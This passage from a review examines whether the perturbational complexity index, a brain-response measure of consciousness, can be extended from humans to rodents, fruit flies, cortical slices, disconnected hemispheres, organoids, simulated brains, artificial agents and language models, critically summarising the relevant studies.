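Claar and colleagues point out that a mouse has about 71 million neurons and a person about 86 billion. Primates have proportionally more neurons linking one cortical area to another, while mice have more linking the cortex to the thalamus. Current from a wire excites passing nerve fibres directly, whereas a magnetic pulse acts mainly through synapses, the junctions between neurons. The typical mouse response, with one peak at 25 milliseconds and another at 180, does not appear in human recordings. Similar scores, such as 46 for a mouse and 48 for a person, therefore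 do not show that their brains are almost equally complex, let alone equally conscious.

The rodent studies took from human research the comparison between waking and anaesthesia within one individual. Because the wires and electrodes stay in place, their position affects both scores and cannot easily explain the difference between them. A cutoff does not have this control, because it must classify an individual from a single score, even if nobody has measured that individual in another state.

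Every mouse scored lower under isoflurane than awake, but the published standard errors imply standard deviations of about 20 points awake and 13 under isoflurane. If the scores were normally distributed, a single cutoff of 30 would misclassify about 22% of the waking sessions and 16% of the anaesthetised ones. Separate cutoffs for deep and shallow pulses would probably misclassify fewer sessions, since these figures combine both.

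A laboratory could set a cutoff for rats stimulated at one depth with one arrangement of electrodes, but it would be calibrated against reactions to a tail pinch, so it would only indicate whether a rat was likely to react. In humans, results from people who were dreaming or had been given ketamine showed that the index does not simply follow responsiveness. The rodent experiments have no such check. Interpreting them also requires assuming that an awake rat is conscious. Even if rats had no experiences, anaesthetics could still silence their neurons and produce the same difference in the index between awake and anaesthetised animals.

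### Complex activity in rats that did not wake

Spontaneous brain activity is easier to record than responses to a pulse. *Exploring effects of anesthesia on complexity, differentiation, and integrated information* (Nilsen, Arena and Storm, 2024) compared the two approaches in rats and suggests that spontaneous measures may be more practical for some clinical purposes. An experiment with such measures produced the clearest mismatch between complexity and behaviour in animals.

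In *Level of Consciousness Is Dissociable from Electroencephalographic Measures of Cortical Connectivity*, Pal, Li and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from rats breathing a constant concentration of sevoflurane while a fine probe released a drug into either the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, or the parietal cortex, further back. The drug was either carbachol, which mimics the chemical messenger acetylcholine, or noradrenaline, another of the brain's messengers.

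Carbachol in the prefrontal cortex woke the rats, judging by their behaviour. All 11 turned upright or tried to, and four regained complete mobility. The other three treatments produced no signs of waking.

Pal and colleagues measured complexity by converting each electrode's signal into zeros and ones and counting its patterns with the Lempel-Ziv method. They then divided the count by the average for 50 scrambled versions of the signal with the same frequencies. The table gives the results for the frontal electrode.

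| Drug and site | Rats | Signs of waking | Awake | Sevoflurane alone | Sevoflurane and drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbachol, prefrontal | 10 | Yes | 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0 |
| Carbachol, parietal | 11 | No | 1.0 | 0.78 | 0.97 |
| Noradrenaline, prefrontal | 8 | No | 1.1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Noradrenaline, parietal | 11 | No | 1.0 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Complexity returned to its waking level in the rats that woke, and rose most of the way back to that level in the rats that did not. The researchers repeated the prefrontal carbachol treatment with 30 electrodes, which let them measure variety across the cortex as well as over time. In the four rats with usable recordings, complexity fell from 0.92 to 0.76 under sevoflurane and recovered to 0.90 with carbachol.

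Connectivity, measured as synchrony between electrodes at 85 to 125 cycles per second, fell from 0.49 to 0.29 under sevoflurane, on a scale from 0 to 1. It was still 0.30 when the rats given carbachol in the prefrontal cortex were trying to stand, and it recovered only after the gas was turned off. Low synchrony at these frequencies therefore seems to be an effect of the anaesthetic rather than a sign of unconsciousness.

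Pal and colleagues interpret the complexity results as showing that complexity can vary independently of the level of consciousness, which they define by observable behaviour such as wakeful movement. They suggest that complexity may depend more closely on acetylcholine, which rose in the cortex after all four treatments. If acetylcholine can raise complexity without restoring consciousness, then REM sleep and ketamine, which both involve high acetylcholine, provide weaker evidence than they seem to that complexity tracks consciousness in humans.

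Alternatively, the motionless rats may have been conscious, like the human volunteers on ketamine who dreamed while unresponsive. Carbachol in the prefrontal cortex might have restored the ability to act, while the other treatments restored only experience. The experiment cannot exclude this possibility because the rats were in a sealed chamber, so the researchers could not pinch or prod them and could only watch for spontaneous movement. The researchers advise caution for this reason.

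Pal and colleagues gave no pulses, so neither reading applies directly to the perturbational index. Psilocybin and low doses of ketamine make people's spontaneous EEG more complex without significantly changing the index, so it might have stayed low in the motionless rats. Researchers could test this by repeating the drug treatments and delivering pulses through wires in the cortex. If PCI-ST rose only in the rats that moved, it would match behaviour better than spontaneous complexity does. If it rose in all four groups, both readings would remain possible.

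### Fruit flies and brains without a layered cortex

Anaesthesia also simplifies brain activity in insects. In *General anaesthesia reduces complexity and temporal asymmetry of the informational structures*, Muñoz, Leung and colleagues (2020) analysed recordings from fruit flies before and during exposure to isoflurane. A 16-electrode probe recorded 18 seconds of activity in each condition, and the anaesthetised flies did not respond to puffs of air. Complexity fell under isoflurane, even in the signal from a single electrode.

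This study used spontaneous activity, so it gives no value for the index. Its measure, called statistical complexity, also differs from a count of patterns. It groups together all the past sequences that lead to the same predictions about what comes next, and calls each group a causal state. If P(Sᵢ) is the probability of being in state Sᵢ, then

C = −Σ P(Sᵢ) log₂ P(Sᵢ)

A series of fair coin tosses has only one causal state, because past results don't help to predict the next toss, so C is 0. The sequence 010101… has two equally likely states, one after a 0 and one after a 1, so C is 1 bit. The Lempel-Ziv method instead gives the coin tosses the higher score. Falls in complexity in flies and in people can therefore be changes in different properties.

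A true perturbational test on a fly would need much smaller equipment. The 16 electrodes spanned less than 0.4 millimetres, about half of the fly's brain, while the two wires that stimulated the rats were about 0.5 millimetres apart. A current between wires that far apart could excite much of a fly's brain at once, so the response would reveal little about how one part affects another. Light might work better because it can activate chosen cells in flies whose neurons have been genetically altered to respond to it.

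Researchers would also have to decide where to stimulate. In mice, the score depends on whether the pulse reaches the deep cortical layers that connect to the thalamus. Insects, birds and octopuses have no six-layered cortex, so researchers would have no corresponding layer to target. A low score might mean the animal was unconscious, or only that the pulse had reached the wrong structure. To tell these possibilities apart, researchers would need to map the responses from many sites in awake animals and choose the sites before testing other states.

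Researchers would also have to choose a suitable period to score for each species. The rat and mouse studies scored responses lasting more than half a second, which suits circuits in which the thalamus takes about 150 milliseconds to restart the cortex. Signals in a very small brain might end much sooner, leaving mostly background activity in a half-second recording. After choosing the period, researchers would have to compare waking with natural sleep and with several anaesthetics in the same animals. The resulting scale would apply only to that species and set-up, and researchers would still be judging unconsciousness by a failure to respond.

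## Brain slices, disconnected hemispheres and organoids

A slice of ferret cortex in a dish gives a more complex response to an electrical pulse after drugs move it out of its slow, sleep-like rhythm. The researchers who measured this with a version of the index do not think the slice becomes conscious. Opinions differ more about the large areas of human cortex that surgeons disconnect to stop severe epileptic seizures, and about brain organoids, which researchers grow from stem cells. Isolated tissue cannot report anything or flinch from a pinch as a rat can.

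### Cortical slices

For *Bistability, Causality, and Complexity in Cortical Networks* (2017), D'Andola, Rebollo and colleagues cut slices 0.4 millimetres thick from the visual cortex of ferrets. Without drugs, the neurons in these slices fire together for about 0.3 seconds and then fall silent for almost five seconds, much as cortical neurons do in deep sleep. The researchers laid 16 electrodes over an area of about 3 by 0.9 millimetres and gave each slice 15 brief pulses of current, roughly ten seconds apart.

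These electrodes pick up the firing of nearby neurons, so the researchers did not need to estimate sources. They entered a 1 in the response matrix wherever firing was significantly higher or lower than before the pulse, then calculated the score with Casali's formula and called it slice PCI. The table shows the firing rate and irregularity of spontaneous activity relative to their values without drugs.

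| Condition | Slices | Firing rate | Irregularity | Slice PCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No drug (slow rhythm) | 29 | 1 | 1 | 0.103 |
| Noradrenaline and carbachol | 14 | 1.48 | 1.39 | 0.184 |
| Kainate | 15 | 2.56 | 1.71 | 0.117 |

Noradrenaline and carbachol together imitate the chemistry of an awake cortex. With these drugs, the neurons fell silent only briefly after a pulse, then fired in a series of waves time-locked to it for up to two seconds. Kainate, which excites neurons more directly, made them fire faster and more irregularly than the other two drugs did, but their later firing had no fixed timing relative to the pulse, and the score did not rise significantly. Slice PCI therefore doesn't simply measure how excitable or disorderly the tissue is. In 21 slices from other parts of the cortex, however, kainate did raise the score, although by less than noradrenaline and carbachol did.

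In *Impact of GABAA and GABAB Inhibition on Cortical Dynamics and Perturbational Complexity*, Barbero-Castillo, Mateos-Aparicio and colleagues (2021) repeated the experiment with a stronger treatment. As well as using the same two drugs, they cooled the slices by two degrees and lowered the calcium in the surrounding fluid, which broke up the slow rhythm more completely. Slice PCI rose from 0.103 to 0.141 in 20 slices. When the researchers then blocked inhibition between neurons with increasing doses of another drug, slice PCI fell. At the highest dose it was lower than during the original slow rhythm, and the activity had begun to resemble an epileptic seizure.

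In the same study, the average score fell slightly from 0.092 with 15 pulses to 0.083 with 30, then stayed about the same up to 100. The 2017 study used 15 pulses, so its values may be a little too high.

All these averages, even 0.184, are below both the human cutoff of 0.31 and the average of 0.24 for people in deep sleep. The comparison means very little, though, because the slice matrix has about 6,400 cells and describes two seconds of firing in a few square millimetres of tissue, while Casali's is about 50 times larger and describes 300 milliseconds of current across the whole cortex. D'Andola and colleagues write that slice PCI "has obviously no relevance for consciousness", since nobody has calibrated it against reports. They use it to find out what makes a response complex. They also suggest using slices to look for drugs that might help unresponsive patients, because a slice resembles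 cortex that an injury has cut off from the brainstem.

Tissue simpler than a slice has scored above the human cutoff of 0.31. In *Spontaneous and Perturbational Complexity in Cortical Cultures*, Colombi, Nieus and colleagues (2021) separated the cells of embryonic rat cortex and grew them in a flat layer on a plate of electrodes for five to seven weeks. The neurons connected randomly, without the layers and circuits that a slice preserves. Carbachol raised the index in one of the nine cultures from 0.22 to 0.35. Under the human cutoff, that culture would count as having gained the capacity for consciousness.

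Colombi and colleagues reject any such reading and say that these values cannot be compared with human ones. They were interested in how much the index changed when they gave the cultures carbachol. The drug more than doubled the complexity of the cultures' spontaneous activity, but it raised the index by only 22% on average, compared with about 80% in the ferret slices. Much of the 22% came from one culture whose response shrank, which lowered the source entropy and inflated the score. Without that culture, the rise was 11% and no longer statistically significant. They suggest that a complex response requires an organised circuit as well as the right chemical messengers, although they gave the cultures only one of the two drugs used on the slices.

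### Hemispheres cut off from the body

Consciousness is much more plausible in a disconnected human hemisphere than in a slice. One hemisphere can be enough for consciousness, since people who have had the other removed are still conscious. In a hemispherotomy, surgeons cut the connections between a diseased hemisphere and the rest of the brain to stop seizures from spreading, but leave the hemisphere in the skull with its blood supply. Afterward the patient, usually a child, can describe what she sees and feels, but her reports come from the other hemisphere and don't show whether the disconnected one is conscious.

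In *Are There Islands of Awareness?*, Bayne, Seth and Massimini (2020) asked whether such cortex might have experiences of its own. They defined an island of awareness as a conscious state that is not shaped by sensory input and cannot be expressed through movement. Their candidates were disconnected hemispheres, organoids and brains kept alive outside the body. They proposed looking for islands with measures of complexity, including the perturbational index.

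#### An exchange about generalising the index

In *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, Cecconi, Laureys and Annen object that a measure validated in one kind of system may mean something else in another. A temperature of 40 °C indicates illness in a person at rest but is normal for a bird. Similarly, they argue, the ferret slices' score of about 0.2 would indicate unconsciousness in a person, but researchers would have to recalibrate the measure using reports or behaviour to learn what it means in a slice, and an island of awareness by definition provides neither.

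This makes it harder to calibrate the index for islands than to work out a bird's normal temperature. A vet can compare the temperatures of healthy and sick birds, because sick birds look and behave differently.

Cecconi and colleagues also doubt that complexity is enough for consciousness. Experience has other general features, such as a first-person point of view and a sense of the present moment, and a complex network might lack them.

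Bayne and colleagues answered in a letter titled *From Complexity to Consciousness*. They agree that scores from slices and from people are not directly comparable, and that it is difficult to choose the right scale for a new system. But they treat complexity as a marker of consciousness, not a definition of it, just as crying is a marker of pain. They then defend using the marker outside the population in which researchers validated it:

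- Anyone who thinks that animals are conscious already relies on markers validated in people.
- Disconnected hemispheres and organoids consist of neurons, so the doubts that people have about consciousness in silicon do not arise.
- Complexity could help to explain why experience is unified and rich, so its link with consciousness is more than a correlation.

The comparison with animals is only partly convincing, because researchers can check a marker to some extent against a rat's waking, sleeping and avoidance of pain, but have no such independent check for a disconnected hemisphere. The point about neurons is strongest for the hemisphere, which developed as part of a conscious person's brain. It is weaker for organoids, because slices and cultures also consist of neurons and few people think they are conscious.

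#### Slow waves in disconnected cortex

*Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex* (Colombo, Favaro and colleagues, 2025) compared EEG recordings from ten awake children before and after surgery. The operation had disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large area at the back of one hemisphere in the other three. The later recordings were made between seven months and almost three years after surgery. The three researchers who wrote the 2020 article contributed to the study.

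The researchers measured how steeply the strength of the EEG falls from slow frequencies to fast ones. The fall is steeper in deep sleep and under most anaesthetics than in waking, but it stays close to its waking level in people who dream under ketamine. For comparison, they used recordings of 44 healthy children during a nap.

After surgery, the connected side of the brain gave values typical of waking. The disconnected side gave values between those of ordinary and deep non-REM sleep. In nine of the ten patients, its value was outside the range for the healthy children when awake, and in the tenth it was below the values for all but one of those children. Cortex can evidently stay in a sleep-like state for years while the rest of the brain is awake.

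Colombo and colleagues conclude that the pattern is consistent with absent or reduced awareness. They recorded only spontaneous EEG and gave no pulses, so they did not measure the index in disconnected cortex.

Slow waves are also weaker evidence of unconsciousness than they may seem. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic disorder, can have very strong slow waves while awake and conscious. Some minimally conscious patients with a high index can have them too, and some people dream in deep sleep, when slow waves are common. The waves in the disconnected cortex were also smaller and slower than those of normal sleep, and they occurred without spindles, the short bursts of faster rhythm that depend on the thalamus.

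Two earlier fMRI studies had suggested a different answer. They found that activity in different areas of a disconnected hemisphere still rises and falls together, forming the same networks as in a healthy brain at rest. One of these networks is active when people daydream, and one of the studies raised the possibility that such a hemisphere is an island of awareness. But the networks can also persist in deep sleep, under anaesthesia and in coma, so their presence is not good evidence of consciousness.

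Colombo and colleagues suggest TMS-EEG as a next step. Averaging would remove most of the slow waves, as it does in brain-injured patients. But the patient would hear the coil click with her connected hemisphere, and that hemisphere's response could reach the electrodes over the disconnected one, so masking the noise would be essential.

For comparison, researchers could stimulate the connected hemisphere in the same patients while they are awake and again in deep sleep, then wake them to ask about dreams. This would show how a single hemisphere scores in people who can report their experiences.

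The index would still be uncalibrated for cortex without a thalamus. In mice, a loop through the thalamus seems to produce the late part of the response. A disconnected hemisphere has lost that loop, so it might score low for that reason alone. Researchers want to find out, among other things, whether cortex can be conscious without the loop.

In some patients, the disconnected cortex still receives signals from the nose, so researchers may also be able to test whether it responds differently to familiar and unfamiliar smells. A difference would show that the cortex still processes information, but not that it is conscious, because people process a good deal of information unconsciously.

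### Organoids

Lavazza and Massimini (2018), in *Cerebral organoids*, proposed developing a version of the index for organoids. Organoids were then about 4 millimetres across and resembled a fetal brain in some respects, with connected neurons that fired spontaneously. Lavazza and Massimini thought conscious organoids were a remote prospect but wanted a test ready in case researchers grew more developed ones. If an organoid could feel pain, researchers ought to weigh its interests, and they could not simply anaesthetise it, because this would alter the activity they wanted to study.

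#### What a test would need

A magnetic coil would be a poor source of pulses because it would stimulate the whole organoid at once. Lavazza and Massimini suggest instead stimulating genetically altered neurons with light and recording the response with calcium imaging, in which neurons glow more brightly when they fire. Calcium imaging can follow many individual neurons, but the glow changes more slowly than voltage does, so researchers would have to choose a new time window and the scores would be on a new scale.

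Electrodes are the alternative, but a flat array touches only one side of a round organoid. Organoids also vary a great deal and have no fixed front or back, so researchers could not be sure of stimulating the same place in any two of them. In mice, moving the stimulation site by half a millimetre can change the index as much as anaesthesia does.

Reference states are the hardest requirement. Lavazza and Massimini would start with adults who are awake, asleep, dreaming, anaesthetised or brain-injured, then move gradually to newborns, other primates, rodents and finally organoids. They hope this would allow at least "a coarse comparison on a common scale", but leave open how to find a valid cutoff. Reports are unavailable from newborns onward, and organoids provide no behaviour either.

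Drugs could put an organoid into different states, as they do with slices. If carbachol raised the organoid's score, this would show that the measure responds to a change in the tissue, but not whether the organoid was conscious before or after the drug.

Owen, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Theoretical Neurobiology of Consciousness Applied to Human Cerebral Organoids* that an organoid, unlike an unresponsive patient, has no history of talking or acting deliberately. With the patient, doctors are asking whether an ability that the patient certainly once had has survived the injury.

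#### Sceptics and advocates of precaution

Many scientists think it is premature to ask whether organoids could be conscious. Wood, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Facing the possibility of consciousness in human brain organoids*, set out the sceptics' case and respond to it. Henry Greely of Stanford University stresses that organoids lack a hippocampus, a cerebellum and a cortex divided into two halves with distinct lobes. The largest contain tens of millions of neurons, fewer than an adult mouse has. Other sceptics argue that the networks needed for consciousness develop only in a brain that receives sensory input and acts on its surroundings. The International Society for Stem Cell Research exempts organoids from some ethical review because it sees no biological evidence that they are conscious or feel pain.

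Wood and colleagues reply that many of these limits are temporary, since researchers are already adding blood vessels and immune cells and joining organoids that model different regions. They also compare brain organoids with heart organoids, which begin to beat once they are mature enough. If brain organoids acquire one brain function after another, sceptics need to explain why consciousness alone would never appear. The argument applies mainly to organoids with several connected regions.

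The heart comparison supports the idea that an organoid could be conscious better than it supports any way of detecting that consciousness. Researchers know that a heart organoid has matured because they can see it beat under a microscope, but they have no comparable observation for consciousness.

Some organoids produce rhythms similar to the EEG of premature babies. A computer model trained on recordings from babies born at 24 to 38 weeks could estimate an organoid's age from its electrical activity. Owen and colleagues caution that this does not establish that organoids have similar experiences. Premature babies cannot report experiences either, so they would not be a reliable reference group.

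A perturbational score is unlikely to settle this dispute. Sceptics could dismiss a score of 0.35 because a culture of rat neurons has scored the same, while advocates of precaution could dismiss a score of 0.10 because the pulse might have reached the wrong place or the recording might have missed the relevant activity. A score that rose steadily as organoids matured might still be a sensible reason for closer ethical review, which does not require proof.

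Nobody has identified a conscious organoid, so researchers have no cases from which to calculate a test's sensitivity. To calculate its specificity, they would have to assume that some organoids are unconscious, which is what the sceptics and their critics disagree about.

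## Simulated brains and engineered agents

Computer programs can respond to a simulated pulse in complex ways, and researchers have adapted the index to score these responses. Testing a program avoids some of the technical problems of testing slices and organoids, because researchers can stimulate any part of it, record every variable and repeat a run exactly. But there is no program that researchers agree is conscious, so they have nothing to calibrate the scores against.

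### A pulse in a simulated brain

Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025), in *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, simulated a brain as 84 regions, connected according to a brain scan of one healthy person. Each region is described by the average firing rate and average voltage of its neurons. A region tends to settle into either a low-firing or a high-firing state, and random noise can push it from one to the other. A setting called global coupling controls how strongly the regions influence one another.

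The simulated pulse is a brief current into one region of the cortex. For the next ten seconds, the program records a 1 for each region whose firing rate is above a fixed threshold and a 0 for the others. The researchers scored the resulting table with Casali's formula. They then ran the simulation again with exactly the same random noise but no pulse, and divided one score by the other:

simulated PCI = score with the pulse / score without the pulse

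A value of 1 means the two runs were equally complex. The human cutoff of 0.31 cannot apply to this ratio, because even a pulse with no effect would score 1.

Because the simulation repeats the same background activity in both runs, any difference between them must come from the pulse. Experimenters cannot rerun a real brain this way and have to average many responses to get close to this. However, the ratio compares only the overall complexity of the two runs, so a pulse that replaced one complex pattern with another equally complex one would score 1, even if it changed the activity of every region.

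The effect of a pulse depended mainly on the coupling.

| Coupling | Activity without a pulse | Effect of a pulse on complexity |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (0.27) | Regions switch on and off almost independently | Little |
| Intermediate (about 0.55) | Groups of regions switch on together in irregular cascades | Up to a fivefold increase |
| Strong (0.65) | Most regions stay in the high-firing state | Little |

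With weak coupling, adding noise made regions switch on more often but did not coordinate them. With strong coupling, each region received so much input from the others that a pulse could hardly change its state. Cascades of many sizes required both intermediate coupling and a moderate amount of noise. This agrees with the original reasoning behind the index.

The peak may look sharper than it is. For each combination of coupling and noise, Breyton and colleagues reported the highest ratio from any site and starting time. They stimulated 17 sites, with 140 trials per site near the peak but only six per site elsewhere, so each reported value is the highest of 2,380 trials near the peak but of only 102 elsewhere. More trials tend to produce a higher maximum even if the pulses are no more effective. This is unlikely to explain all of a fivefold increase, but equal numbers of trials would have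 made a fairer comparison. Taking the maximum also hides the pulses near the peak that lowered complexity by breaking up a cascade.

#### Comparison with human recordings

Breyton and colleagues assumed that a change in a person's state acts like a change in the model's coupling, and looked for signs of this in ordinary EEG. They did not simulate any anaesthetic. In the model, pulses had the greatest effect at the settings where spontaneous activity was most "fluid", meaning that the correlations between regions kept shifting from one pattern to another. If the same is true of brains, fluidity should be low in people whose index is low.

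The researchers tested this on EEG recordings from 15 people in the 2015 experiment with propofol, xenon and ketamine. Like the index, fluidity perfectly separated the 20 recordings from people who were awake or later reported a ketamine dream from the 10 recordings of people who reported nothing.

This supports a link between the index and spontaneous activity in people, but it does not directly test the simulated scores. The researchers did not fit the model to any of the 15 volunteers or compare a simulated value with a volunteer's own index. A drug might also reduce both fluidity and the index by some route other than coupling. Breyton and colleagues consider the ten-second window a major limitation, since the human index covers only a few hundred milliseconds. They doubt that it affects their conclusion, because the model has no fixed timescale.

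The Lempel-Ziv complexity of the model's spontaneous activity rose sharply at intermediate coupling and stayed high at strong coupling, even though pulses had little effect there.

#### What a simulated score can show

The whole simulated brain has 168 variables, and nobody supposes that it has experiences. Yet it can reproduce the kind of response that accompanies consciousness in people, so a complex response cannot be sufficient evidence of consciousness in every kind of system. This does not weaken the use of the index in patients, whose brains are like those of the people on whom researchers set the cutoff.

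The scores cannot settle whether a much more detailed simulation would be conscious, because people who disagree about this would expect the same score from the same simulation. Supporters of IIT, for example, deny that simulating a brain on an ordinary computer would make the computer conscious.

Simulations are more useful for testing explanations of the human results. Breyton and colleagues cite other models in which neurons become less responsive after firing. Adjusting this one property makes the simulated activity resemble either waking or deep sleep, with realistic values of the index. This fits the proposal that the index is lower in sleeping people and vegetative patients because their neurons fall silent together.

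### Agents with a shared workspace

A simulated brain copies the structure of a real one. Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, instead built small artificial agents around ideas from theories of consciousness and measured what happened when parts of the agents were missing. One of these theories is global workspace theory, according to which information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once.

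The agents moved around a simple room on a grid for up to 32 steps. During an episode, they saw two brief cues, a colour and a type of object, and later had to report each in turn. Phua trained them to copy the actions of a program that already knew the correct answers. Three types of agent received a complexity score:

- The feedforward agent chose each action from what it could see at that moment and had no memory.
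- The recurrent agent also had a memory of 64 numbers, which it updated at every step.
- The workspace agent had this memory and a shared store with four slots, each holding 16 numbers. The part of the agent that chose actions read from all four slots.

To calculate the score, called PCI-A, Phua injected a burst of random noise into the workspace, recorded how the workspace changed over the following steps, converted the recording into zeros and ones, and compressed it. A larger compressed file meant a higher score. Phua trained 20 copies of each agent from different random starting points.

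| Agent | Average PCI-A | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | 0.84 | 0.18 |
| Recurrent | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Workspace | 0.33 | 0.02 |

The workspace agent scored less than half as high as either of the other two. Its score is more than 20 standard deviations below the recurrent agent's, so random variation in training cannot explain the gap. The result contradicts the simple expectation that agents with more tightly connected parts will respond in more complex ways.

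#### Why the workspace lowered the score

Phua suggests three reasons, which may all be partly correct. First, the workspace is a bottleneck. When many parts of an agent depend on the same few numbers, their activity becomes redundant, and a compression program can store one pattern and copy it. Second, training may have left the workspace with a small set of useful states, so it soon returned to one of them after a disturbance. Third, the other agents may have scored high because their activity was disordered, which compression cannot distinguish from organised variety.

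The low score is less surprising given that the human index is also low for a slow wave, however far it spreads. Strong connections can make a response simpler, as they did in the simulated brain. Phua tested the expectation that more integration means a higher score, but that expectation leaves out differentiation, which the index is also meant to reflect.

Phua's procedure also omits three steps of the original method: averaging, the significance test and division by source entropy. Without averaging and a significance test, activity unrelated to the pulse can raise the score. This matters most for the recurrent and feedforward agents if their activity was as disordered as Phua suggests.

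It is also unclear what the comparison measures, because the feedforward and recurrent agents have no workspace. Phua does not say where the noise entered them or which of their variables were recorded. The feedforward agent has no memory, so a pulse could barely have lasting effects. It could affect later steps only by changing the agent's action and therefore what the agent saw next. The agent's score of 0.84 may therefore reflect its changing view of the room more than any response to the pulse.

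The agents also differed in performance. In the memory task, cues arrived only through the workspace, so the workspace agent received them and the other two had to guess. The workspace agent chose the correct action on 91% of steps. The other two did so on about 16% and 15%, close to the 14% expected from choosing at random among seven actions. A difference caused by performance could therefore easily be mistaken for an effect of the workspace itself.

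All three scores are above the human cutoff of 0.31, which would imply that every agent had the capacity for consciousness. The agent with no memory scores highest. Phua states that the agents are not conscious and that the result applies to this implementation. The result shows that the complexity of a recording from inside a program cannot serve as a general measure of integration, but it does not refute the human index or IIT.

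#### A corrected score

Phua tried to remove the effect of disordered failure by comparing each agent with itself:

ΔPCI = PCI-A on correct trials − PCI-A on incorrect trials

A positive value means the agent's activity was more complex when it succeeded. If failure merely made activity more disordered, the value would be negative.

Phua tested how well different measures predicted the loss of accuracy when agents faced unfamiliar conditions. A measure of how widely information was shared across the workspace accounted for about 15% of the variation in this loss. Adding the corrected index, ΔPCI, raised this only to about 17%. Agents with higher ΔPCI tended to lose more accuracy, so a higher value did not indicate a more capable agent.

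ΔPCI also uses success on a task to decide which complexity counts. The human index was designed to avoid relying on behaviour, and a dreaming person has no task to succeed at. The subtraction requires enough successful and failed trials. In the memory task, the workspace agent reported both cues correctly in 99.5% of episodes, which leaves very few complete failures for comparison.

Another difficulty is that a pulse of the same strength could barely disturb one agent and overwhelm another. In a separate test, noise of only 4% of the normal signal in the workspace cut the workspace agent's accuracy from 100% to 75%. A fourth type of agent, with an added component that monitored its internal state, stayed above 80% with noise of 50%. Phua gives no PCI-A for the fourth agent, so it can't be used to check whether resistance to noise goes with a complex response or a simple one.

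Phua acknowledges that the tasks were simple and that agents trained by trial and error rather than imitation might behave differently. Twenty copies are enough to establish a difference as large as that between 0.78 and 0.33, but too few to detect modest effects. A useful next experiment would pulse a component that all the agents share and give every agent access to the cues, so that the remaining difference in scores would be easier to attribute to the workspace.

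### Proposals for testing machines

Phua measured a score and found that it did not behave as expected. *Beyond mimicry* (Niazi, 2026) proposes a much broader set of tests, the Machine Perturbational Complexity & Agency Battery, but does not yet have any scores. One part adapts the index to computers, and the others test how a system shares information internally, whether it adheres to norms and how well it can repair its own plans.

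The pulse would depend on the system. Niazi suggests flipping bits or randomly changing attention weights in a language model, sending current pulses to a neuromorphic chip (one with circuits modelled on neurons), and stimulating an organoid through electrodes. A computer would then measure the complexity of the internal response, mainly by Lempel-Ziv compression.

The abstract says that pilot studies demonstrate the battery's feasibility. However, the description of the complexity score's pilot study gives only a plan and "expected outcomes", with no measurements. The plan is to test language models, neuromorphic chips and organoids to see whether the score rises with task difficulty in all three. Niazi also acknowledges that the battery has not been validated on a large scale.

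A successful pilot would show that harder tasks produce more complex activity. That would not calibrate the score for consciousness, because people do not become more conscious whenever they do harder arithmetic. Niazi, however, treats complexity as clear evidence of consciousness-related processing if it is organised, rises with task demands and predicts performance in new situations. In Phua's agents, higher marker values went with worse performance in new situations, which is a reason for caution.

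Niazi calls for standard pulse strengths across systems, but it is hard to say when two pulses are equally strong. Computers often store a number in 32 bits. If the number is 0.5, flipping the last bit changes it by less than one ten-millionth, while flipping one of the bits that set its size turns it into roughly 1.7 × 10³⁸. Neither flip has an obvious equivalent in a current passed through living tissue.

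The earlier *Neuromorphic Correlates of Artificial Consciousness* (Ulhaq, 2024) proposes measuring Φ, the quantity that IIT identifies with the amount of consciousness, in living brains. Engineers would then train a simulated network of spiking neurons until its Φ matched, and finally build the network in hardware. The paper describes the index's human results as background but does not propose giving a machine a pulse and scoring the response.

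Ulhaq reports no experiment and accepts that the first step, calculating Φ for a whole brain, is practically impossible. A system of ten parts that can each be on or off has 1,024 possible states, and each added part doubles that number. Researchers can estimate related quantities from EEG, but matching an estimate would not guarantee matching Φ itself.

Training a system to reach a target score also makes that score weaker evidence of consciousness. If engineers trained a network until its response to a pulse scored 0.50, the score would show that the training had worked, but they would need some other reason to think the network had become conscious. The scores in the human studies do not have this problem, because nobody trained the volunteers to produce complex responses.

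### Language models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a perturbational complexity score for a large language model. The closest studies either measure a model's ongoing activity or change its inputs and examine its answers.

Ugail and Howard (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Analysis Reveals Functional Regimes in Large Language Models*, studied GPT-2-medium, a small language model by current standards. They recorded 128 internal values as the model produced 256 tokens (words or parts of words). Their index combines how long fluctuations in these values persist with how much the synchrony between the values changes over time. They did not apply a pulse or compress anything, so their index has little in common with PCI beyond its origin in neuroscience.

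They compared normal explanations with repetitive text, very random text and the output of two damaged versions of the model. Each condition had 15 trials. The table gives the average score for all four recorded layers and for the two earliest ones alone.

| Condition | All four layers | Two earliest layers |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining or reasoning | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Repeating a word or phrase | −0.58 | −0.79 |
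| Choosing words very randomly | −0.19 | −0.05 |
| Most attention heads removed from the last four layers | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| Noise added to the last four layers | 0.19 | 0.19 |

The scores have no absolute meaning because Ugail and Howard expressed each component relative to its average over all 75 trials. The overall average is therefore always zero, and adding another condition would change every score. They also set the first component to peak at a value typical of the waking human brain, without evidence that this value has special importance in a language model.

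The differences are also uncertain because the reported significance tests don't match the published standard errors. For example, the averages and standard errors for reasoning and repetition give a test statistic of about 7.9, but the paper reports 2.48, which was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

The oddest result was that removing attention heads (the components that let the model draw on earlier words) from much later layers more than doubled the score in the early layers. Activity passes from early layers to late ones, so the removal could have affected the early layers only by changing the text, which the model takes as input when it generates the next word. The score may therefore partly reflect the content of that text.

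A true pulse experiment would face the same problem. If a pulse changed one word, everything the model wrote afterwards might differ, and the recording would mix the direct effect of the pulse with the effect of the new text. Researchers could avoid this by feeding the model the same words with and without the pulse and comparing its internal activity. They would also have to decide whether to follow the response from layer to layer or from word to word, since the two would give different response matrices.

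The score would also depend on where in the model researchers recorded. *A commentary on "Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models"* (Dehaene and Naccache, 2026) discusses a report by Anthropic researchers that the middle layers of a language model contain a structure resembling a global workspace. If this structure acts as a bottleneck like the one in Phua's agents, a recording from those layers might score lower than one from elsewhere in the model.

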